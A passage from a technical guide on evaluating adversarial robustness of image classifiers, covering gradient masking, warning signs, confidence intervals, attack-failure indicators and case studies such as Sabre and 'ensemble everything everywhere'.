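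The attack can also make two curves cross. If PGD works badly on one of the two networks at large budgets, that network's curve will flatten and may cross the other, even though the true curves do not cross.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur when an attack works properly. Most of them should not occur because an attacker with more steps, more knowledge or a larger budget can always copy a weaker attacker. If the stronger attacker does worse, their attack is using those advantages badly.

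Attack success should rise with the budget, because every change that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255. Fidel and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to ignore noise. A targeted Carlini-Wagner attack left its accuracy at 90% at L2 budgets of both 3 and 10. HopSkipJump, a targeted attack that uses only the returned labels, left it at 43% and 29%, so there were adversarial examples that the gradient attack failed to find.

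However, a level stretch can be genuine. Network B's curve is level from 0.04 to 0.40 because no image has a distance in that range. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or white. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white therefore ignores almost every L-infinity change below 0.5, so its curve stays level for a long way and then jumps.

With no limit on the change, success should reach 100%, since the attacker could replace the picture with a photograph of something else. The budget axis should extend far enough to show this. Besides the grey-image limit at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues give a limit for MNIST. The median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with another label is less than 9, so a larger median distance in a paper's results is a mistake. A curve that stops short of 100% does not imply gradient masking if the examples were optimised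 against a different network, or if the attack was at fault because its run was too short.

A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one. If it does, the iterative attack has probably become stuck in a local optimum. Steps too small to reach the edge of the budget have the same effect. Overfitting to a few fixed patterns also caused this problem in the attack on random resizing and padding, which needed repair even though its gradients were sound.

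Attacks that lack access to a model's weights should not beat attacks that have it. RobustBench has a clear example of this problem in SODEF, the defence whose evaluators had relied on misleading adjoint gradients. AutoAttack left SODEF with 71.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding adversarial examples made on SODEF's underlying network cut that to 64.20%, below the 66.56% that RobustBench lists for the underlying network alone.

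Carlini and colleagues advise making this comparison image by image, because it is normal for a few images to fall only to the black-box attack, but a large number suggests gradient masking. The comparison is unfair if the black-box attack had 100,000 queries and PGD had ten steps. If the defence is random, the black-box attack may also have succeeded by chance.

Finally, random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the best of 100,000 random changes of length 1 moves it only about 0.08 in any direction chosen beforehand. If such a change crosses a roughly flat decision boundary, a gradient-based attack should succeed with a change less than a tenth as long. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about 100 images, starting far from the original and moving closer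 after each success. This test is misleading for a randomised defence, because it may make a few errors by chance over so many predictions.

*Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of these checks. Its default threshold for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results is 0.15. If that means 15 percentage points of accuracy, the threshold is too lenient, because the 13-point gap that exposed thermometer encoding would fall below it.

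The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence than their presence. Carlini and colleagues say that a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item on their own, longer checklist, and that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all.

### When a curve levels off

If an iteration curve is still rising, the attack needs more steps. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million. Their usual test is to double the number of steps and check that success does not rise.

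A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the attack may have succeeded on every vulnerable image or may be stuck. The MNIST network that Croce and colleagues attacked in L2 passes the doubling test easily. At a budget of 1.5, the Carlini-Wagner attack left 77.4% accuracy with 10,000 steps and 77.6% with 100,000, a difference of one image in 500. But Croce and colleagues' linear-region attack, which does not use gradient descent on a loss, left 25.8%, so the Carlini-Wagner figure was more than 50 points too high.

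Mądry and colleagues had trained that network against L-infinity attacks, and in their own experiment extra restarts also made little difference. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended in very different places, but the final losses on each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that other attacks using the same kind of gradient would probably not do much better. Later tests have largely supported this conclusion within the L-infinity budget used in training, but the L2 result shows that it can't be relied on for another norm.

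The curve for draws per step can be misleading in the same way. Fidel and colleagues averaged the Carlini-Wagner gradient over ten points near the current image and found almost no effect, which they took as a sign of robustness. But those points lay within 0.01 of the image, and training had flattened the loss out to an L2 distance of 3, which probably made all ten gradients useless. The results for DIGN were also nearly level between five and 30 draws, but probably because there were too few draws.

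To tell whether an attack has converged or is stuck, the evaluator has to run another attack that does not share the suspected weakness. If the gradients are suspect, the evaluator could use a label-only attack or adversarial examples made on another network. Running PGD without its random start alongside ordinary PGD adds little evidence, because the two attacks are nearly the same. If several different attacks level off at similar accuracies and fail on mostly the same images, convergence becomes the more likely explanation.

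### Thermometer encoding and adversarial training

The CIFAR-10 results for thermometer encoding include a misleading accuracy and the evidence that it is misleading. All figures below are for an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

| Network | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding alone | The designers' attack | 50% |
| Encoding alone | BPDA | 0% |
| Encoding with adversarial training | The designers' attack | 80% |
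| Encoding with adversarial training | Examples made on another network | 67% |
| Encoding with adversarial training | BPDA | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | PGD | 47% |

Athalye and colleagues plotted accuracy against budget for an undefended network and for each of these three. At a budget of 0.015, BPDA had already cut accuracy to 1% for the encoding alone, while adversarial training alone kept it over 70%.

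The paper's own results cast doubt on the 80% figure. In its black-box test, adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%. These examples were generated without using the encoding or its gradients, yet they caused more errors than an attack written for the defence. The paper's evidence therefore supported an accuracy of at most 67%, and the gap between the two results was a reason to expect the true figure to be lower still.

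Against adversarial training, white-box attacks succeed more often than transferred ones, as expected. Mądry and colleagues reported about 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against white-box attacks and 64% against transferred examples, so knowing the weights helped the attacker a good deal. The claim held up when Athalye and colleagues tested it in 2018. RobustBench now lists the network at 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two points below the 2017 figure after several more years of attack research.

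RobustBench also gives a baseline for judging new claims. Its best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy in April 2026. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on an additional 300 million synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. The 80% robust accuracy claimed for thermometer encoding in 2018 would beat every network on the list today. If a small change to a network's input appears to outperform years of work on adversarial training, it is much more likely to have made the tested attack fail than to have made the network robust to an attacker who can adapt.

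The ranking uses the lowest reported accuracy, which is not always AutoAttack's. Bartoldson's network with MeanSparse, an operator added after training, had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Self-adjusting PGD with BPDA lowered that to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the operator. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares AutoAttack scores, so it still calls MeanSparse the most robust model. Mean robust accuracy across its 98 networks was 53.44%, so a new defence at 60% is above average but well below the best.

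### A certified curve underneath

Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks cannot do. Each certificate gives a radius around an image within which no change can cause an error. The evaluator can draw a curve from these radii by plotting, at each budget, the share of images whose radius is at least that large.

Suppose the certified radii for network A's ten images, in the same order as before, are 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.15, 0.30, 0.28, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.55.

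| L2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 20% |

The true curve lies between the certified curve and the attack curve. At 0.25, three images are vulnerable, five are safe, and the other two could be either. For the image on which the attack failed, the evaluator knows only that the smallest successful change is larger than 0.55. If the certified curve rises above the attack curve for the same classifier, the proof, the attack or the code contains an error.

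The gap between the curves is often wide on real networks, but it is very narrow for one network on RobustBench that its designers trained to be easy to verify. At 8/255, its provable accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so no future attack can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.4 points. However, the network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues does almost as well under attack as this one does on clean images, but its accuracy under attack has no proven guarantee.

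### Sampling error

Every point on a curve also depends on which images the evaluator tested. If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images survive, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The formula fails when no images survive. In that case the upper end of the interval is about $3/n$.

| Images | Interval if half survive | Upper limit if none survive |
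|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 3% |
| 512 | ±4.3 points | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 0.03% |

These intervals account only for the choice of images, so testing more images does not correct the error from a weak attack. The 80% accuracy reported for thermometer encoding was at least 50 points too high, yet on 10,000 images its interval would have been less than one point either way.

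Comparing two attacks on the same images requires a different calculation. Suppose the first attack breaks 500 of 1,000 images and the second breaks 530. If the second breaks 40 images that the first misses, and the first breaks 10 that the second misses, the difference is 3.0 percentage points with an interval of about ±1.4. That interval excludes zero, even though the attacks' separate intervals overlap. Papers should therefore publish results for each image, or at least the number of images that only one attack broke.

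The choice of subset also shifts all the results together. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested on a fixed quarter of the images (2,500 for CIFAR-10) and obtained accuracies about 0.5 points above RobustBench's. A shift of that size is well within sampling error for 2,500 images. The paper also used fewer attacks than the full AutoAttack suite, which could also have raised the accuracies.

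For a random defence, both the images and the draws vary. If $q$ is the probability that the defence mislabels a given image, and the evaluator makes $R$ fresh predictions on each of $N$ images, the variance of the measured success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{R}\right).$$

If an evaluation uses 1,000 images, a quarter of them with each of the error rates used earlier (5%, 30%, 60% and 95%), one prediction per image gives an interval of ±3.1 points around the 47.5% success rate. Ten predictions per image narrow it to ±2.2, and 100 only to ±2.1, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the images. With ten per image, an evaluator who treated the 10,000 predictions as independent would report ±1.0, less than half the correct width.

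Lucas and colleagues draw 95% bands around their curves for randomised smoothing, which makes it easier to judge whether the random and fixed versions really differ. The evaluator can compute such bands without a formula by repeatedly resampling the images, keeping all the draws for each image together. Attacks with random starting points also vary from run to run, so the evaluator should repeat the whole attack with a few seeds and report the spread.

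## Check that a low success rate is not a failed attack

An attack can produce success curves that level off, show none of the five warning signs, and still miss most adversarial examples. The evaluator therefore has to test the attack itself. These tests are listed roughly in order of the effort they require.

| Test | Cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the loss along the attack path | Almost nothing | Steps in the wrong direction, runs that end too early, discarded successes |
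| Reload, remeasure and reclassify the final images | One prediction per image, more for a random defence | Changes outside the budget, wrong labels, lucky draws |
| Compare gradients with finite differences | Some dozens of predictions on ten images | Missing, wrong or misleading gradients |
| Attack ten images with no budget | One short attack | A loss that leads nowhere |
| Plant adversarial examples | A new last layer and one attack per image | An attack too weak for this network |
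| Search a few directions exhaustively | Up to half a million predictions per image | Adversarial examples that gradients miss |
| Write a new attack | Days of work | A wrong objective |

### Gradients, losses and saved images

A finite-difference check compares the gradient that the code returns with a measured change in the loss. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and a small distance $h$, a correct gradient gives

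$$\frac{L(x + hv) - L(x - hv)}{2h} \approx v \cdot \nabla_x L(x).$$

The left side needs two forward passes and no gradient. A good first choice for $v$ is the gradient itself, scaled to length 1. The evaluator should also test some random directions, since a gradient of zero has no direction to test. If the defence is randomised, every pass must use the same random numbers.

Repeating the comparison with larger values of $h$, up to the distance the attacker may move the image, is useful. Disagreement at a small $h$ points to a coding error or a stand-in gradient such as BPDA's (or to rounding, if $h$ is tiny). If the two sides agree at a small $h$ but have opposite signs at a larger one, the gradient is correct but misleading over the distance an attack covers. Ordinary networks also show some disagreement at large distances, so the undefended network is a useful baseline.

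The loss plot should show the real defence's loss for individual images, because an average can hide images on which the attack fails. On an ordinary network, the loss climbs quickly and then levels off. A loss that falls from the first step suggests a sign error, and one that never changes suggests a zero gradient. A jagged line can come from randomness, jumps in the defence or steps that are too large.

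For the last of these checks, the evaluator saves the attacked images as ordinary image files, reloads them and compares each one with the original test image. A separate script should do this so that errors in the attack code don't carry over into the check.

### Sabre: four releases, four wrong gradients

Sabre, a defence presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Carlini (2024) pointed out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that the Sabre paper contained impossible results. It reported about 93% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey. On a dataset of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD. Sabre's designers, Diallo and Patras, replied that the filter also removes noise from clean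 samples. That doesn't explain the result, because an attacker can always submit the clean sample unchanged.

The cause was one line of code in the evaluation, which wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA. The filter is differentiable, so BPDA replaced a useful gradient with the identity. Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original evaluation on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell below 5% with the original seven steps and to 0% with 100 steps. The designers accepted this result and changed the code, and the same thing happened with three further releases.

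| Release | Fault in the gradient | Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA replaced a correct gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| Second | A rounding step sloped the wrong way | Add BPDA to the rounding | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Leave out the rounding during the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

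The second fault shows why finite differences should be computed over more than one distance. The designers had written a "differentiable" rounding function that falls slightly between jumps. If the slope between jumps is -0.01, for example, the function turns 0.20 into 0.198, 0.24 into 0.1976 and 0.30 into 0.297. A check with a very small $h$ would also give a slope of -0.01, so the code would pass. But the slope from 0.20 to 0.30 is 0.99, so an attacker who follows the computed gradient moves the pixel the wrong way.

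Finite differences at a small $h$ would probably have exposed the first fault, and a gradient of zero is a sign of the third. A loss plot should have revealed the fourth, since ordinary PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini didn't establish why that gradient pointed backwards. The second result comes from a CIFAR-10 network that he trained himself with the published code.

The history of the code is also unclear. The designers first described the rounding as a necessary part they had accidentally left out, then said that the fourth release, which has no rounding, matched the original experiments. They had also taken "adaptive attack" to mean the strongest of several standard attacks on each sample, and left attacks designed for Sabre to future work.

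### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned common faults into automatic alarms.

| Indicator | When it raises an alarm | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the code cannot compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Average the gradient |
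| Silent success | The last image fails but an earlier one succeeded | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving at the end | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss |

For unstable predictions, the program draws 100 points within an L2 distance of 0.001 of the image. With $L_0$ for the loss at the image and $L_i$ for the loss at point $i$, it computes

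$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right).$$

The check for incomplete optimisation tracks the best loss so far and measures how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If that share is above 1%, the attack should run for longer. For example, if the best loss rose from 0.1 to 3.1 over the whole run, and from 3.04 to 3.10 in the last ten steps, the share is 2%, which is over the limit.

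The first two indicators need only ten images, and the evaluator checks them before the main attack. The next three use the attack's records. If the attack still fails and no other indicator has shown a problem, the evaluator checks the last one, again on ten images.

Pintor and colleagues found a fault called silent success in the PGD versions of four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. All four returned the last image, even if the attack had found an adversarial example earlier and then lost it. This affected 23% of images in one evaluation of k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in a layer.

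They repeated several flawed evaluations on 100 images each and then made the repairs that the alarms suggested.

| Defence | Accuracy, original attack | Alarms | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 9% |
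| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | Transfer failure | 1% |

The attack on an ordinary adversarially trained network raised no alarms, and the network kept 48% accuracy under attack. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all still raised two alarms, so even the 9% accuracy it measured may be too high. Self-adjusting PGD without gradient averaging had left that defence with 28% or 35%, depending on the loss.

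Alarms are harder to interpret on strong defences. Pintor and colleagues also attacked six recently published robust models, and the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images for each. They call those evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong. An attack can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within a budget of 8/255, and most claims based on adversarial training have held up. The alarm is still a good reason to try another loss. The absence of alarms is only weak evidence that an attack works, as Pintor and colleagues say, because the indicators cover only known faults.

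### Plant an adversarial example and look for it

When an attack fails, the evaluator normally can't know whether an adversarial example existed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by altering the network for each test image so that an adversarial example certainly exists.

1. Sample random points well inside the budget, and others exactly at its edge.
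2. Run all the points through the defended network as far as its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original image and the inner points and one for the edge points. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network. Every edge point is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, to see how easy the task is.

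The new layer's logits have about the same range as the old ones, so an attack that fails on extreme logits will still fail. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require 95%.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested 13 published defences whose original evaluations had all overstated robustness. Eleven of those evaluations failed the test. One defence, by Sarkar and colleagues, had no known break at the time, but the attack used to evaluate it found a planted example for only 4% of images. The fault was that the evaluators had left batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations by their mean and spread, in training mode, so the network kept changing during the attack. When Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found a planted example for every image, and the defence's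 robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

For a defence with a detector, the planted examples must also pass the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might succeed here by luck, because the detector may reject very little on the altered task. A second test reverses the goal and plants examples that the detector rejects. Such an attack will do poorly on at least one of the two tests. The original attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. A new attack scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

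Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the script gave it the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't expose this bug because the altered network makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the task was too easy to reveal anything.

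Moving the class boundary closer to the planted points makes the test harder because it leaves a smaller region where the attack can succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds nearly every time, then comparing the attack with random search. If the two do about equally well, the attack is probably poor. They also found four stronger attacks that had broken the defences they targeted but still scored below 95%, so a low score means that a better attack may exist, even if the current one is already good enough to refute the claim.

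### Search a few directions exhaustively

Planted examples require a change to the network. Lucas and colleagues instead restrict the search to between one and six orthogonal directions and try every point on a regular grid within the budget. Six directions with nine values each give at most $9^6$, or 531,441, points. They also try the same number of random points and run PGD restricted to the same directions. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably the cause.

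The test case was k-winners-take-all, with an L2 budget of 0.5. An image counted as vulnerable if any method found an adversarial example for it. The table shows the share of vulnerable images that each method found.

| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

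A single PGD run missed 8% of the known vulnerable images on the undefended network and 37% on the defended one. Restarts found most of the missed images, but PGD did worse as the number of dimensions grew. Twenty runs found 96% of the vulnerable images in one dimension and only 83% in six. A real attack on CIFAR-10 searches 3,072 dimensions, where restarts are likely to help much less.

The method works only on a deterministic defence, so the evaluator has to fix the random seed of a randomised defence first. The grid also can't show that a defence is robust, because nearly all possible changes to the image lie outside the chosen directions.

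### A defence that passes gradient and black-box attacks

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a defence that resists both gradient and black-box attacks but has almost no robustness. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only the denoiser, on adversarial examples, using a tiny learning rate and at most one pass through the data. The denoiser is fully differentiable and returns nearly the same image it receives. It even has a direct connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients pass through.

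Boytsov and colleagues made a random version by training three such models and picking one at random for each prediction. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, with ResNet-18, a standard small network, as the classifier.

| Attack | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, five restarts | 88% | 89% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% | 70% (with Square Attack added) |
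| Square Attack alone | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with finite-difference gradients | 5% | 64% |
| PGD that bypasses the denoiser's gradient | 0% | 3% |

The single model would look robust to anyone who ran only gradient attacks, but Square Attack quickly shows that it isn't. The random version also looks robust to Square Attack, because its changing scores disrupt the attack's search. Three ordinary networks without denoisers had the same effect, leaving 76% accuracy under Square Attack but only 2% under standard PGD. In the combined defence, the denoiser makes the gradient attacks fail and the random choice makes the black-box attacks fail.

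The largest gap came from classifiers that had first been adversarially trained at 2/255. Under AutoAttack with Square Attack added, the random version kept 90.8% accuracy, far above any network on RobustBench. Adversarial examples made on the classifiers without the denoisers cut that to 18.2%.

Other checks still showed that the attack was failing. For models with the denoiser, accuracy was above zero even at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. Holding the random choice fixed would also reproduce the results in the first column, where Square Attack succeeds almost every time. To write the successful attack, Boytsov and colleagues needed to know what the denoiser does, but the attack was very simple.

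### A full case: "ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at a budget of 8/255 and without adversarial training. The best networks on RobustBench at the time had 73.7% and 42.7%. With a little adversarial training, the defence reached 78% and 51%.

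The defence makes four copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise and small random shifts, and gives them all to one network. Extra classifiers take the network's intermediate layers as input, because an attack on the last layer often leaves earlier ones unaffected. A rule called CrossMax merges the classifiers' logits in three steps.

1. From each classifier's logits, subtract that classifier's highest logit.
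2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any classifier now gives it.
3. For each class, return the third-highest value.

Using the third-highest value prevents any single overconfident classifier from deciding the outcome. However, that value comes from one classifier at a time, and the gradient jumps when the attacker's changes to the image cause a different classifier to supply it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker, but it is also likely to cause gradient masking.

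The evaluation used AutoAttack in its mode for random defences, without an attack designed for CrossMax. The CIFAR-10 result came from 128 images, which gives an interval of about ±8 points. For one CIFAR-100 model, accuracy had fallen to 30.1% by the end of the attack, but the reported robust accuracy was 46.3%, apparently from classifying the finished images again. The gap suggests that many of AutoAttack's successes depended on lucky random draws.

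The designers gave two arguments that CrossMax doesn't mask gradients. When they merged ten ordinary networks, accuracy at 4/255 was 22% with the two subtractions in the order above and 0% with the order reversed. Their first argument relied on a similar comparison on the full defence. But an attack that fails against one order and succeeds against the other would give the same result. Second, they showed that large changes made by following the gradient look like the target class to people, such as a pear turned into two apples. Some of those changes were as large as 128/255, so they show that the gradient is informative over long distances, but not whether small adversarial changes exist.

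Zhang and colleagues tested the standard attack on this defence before redesigning it. They found the spikes in the loss, and the attack passed the planted-example test only about 60% of the time. Their changes, starting with replacing CrossMax with a simple mean, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.0% to 11.3%, and final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 14%.

Those numbers correct the first version of the study, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), which reported accuracy close to zero because of a bug in the attack. Fort (2025) explains the bug in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The largest change was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255,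 which is more than enough to turn any image grey.

Each round respected the budget, so a check inside the attack loop would have passed. Comparing the saved images with the originals would have exposed the error, and the corrected study recommends saving the images to disk for this reason. Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the study's senior author, acknowledged the mistake when Fort reported it in December 2024.

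Fort maintains that the defence has real robustness. With a correct budget, he measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of a larger network. Zhang and colleagues attacked a simpler demonstration version, so this doesn't contradict their 14%. Fort calls his figure preliminary, and like any accuracy under attack, it is only an upper bound on the true robustness. Even if it is accurate, it is less than half the original 48%.

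He also questions whether some of the successful attacks should count. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of possible labels. Like the model, most people took the altered picture of a house for a road and the one of the sea for a mountain. If a change within 8/255 really alters what a picture shows, a classifier that changes its label is not making a mistake. But two selected images and a short list of labels can't show how often that happens. A fairer test would be to show people a random sample of the successful attacks, mixed with unmodified images, and let them choose from all 100 classes.
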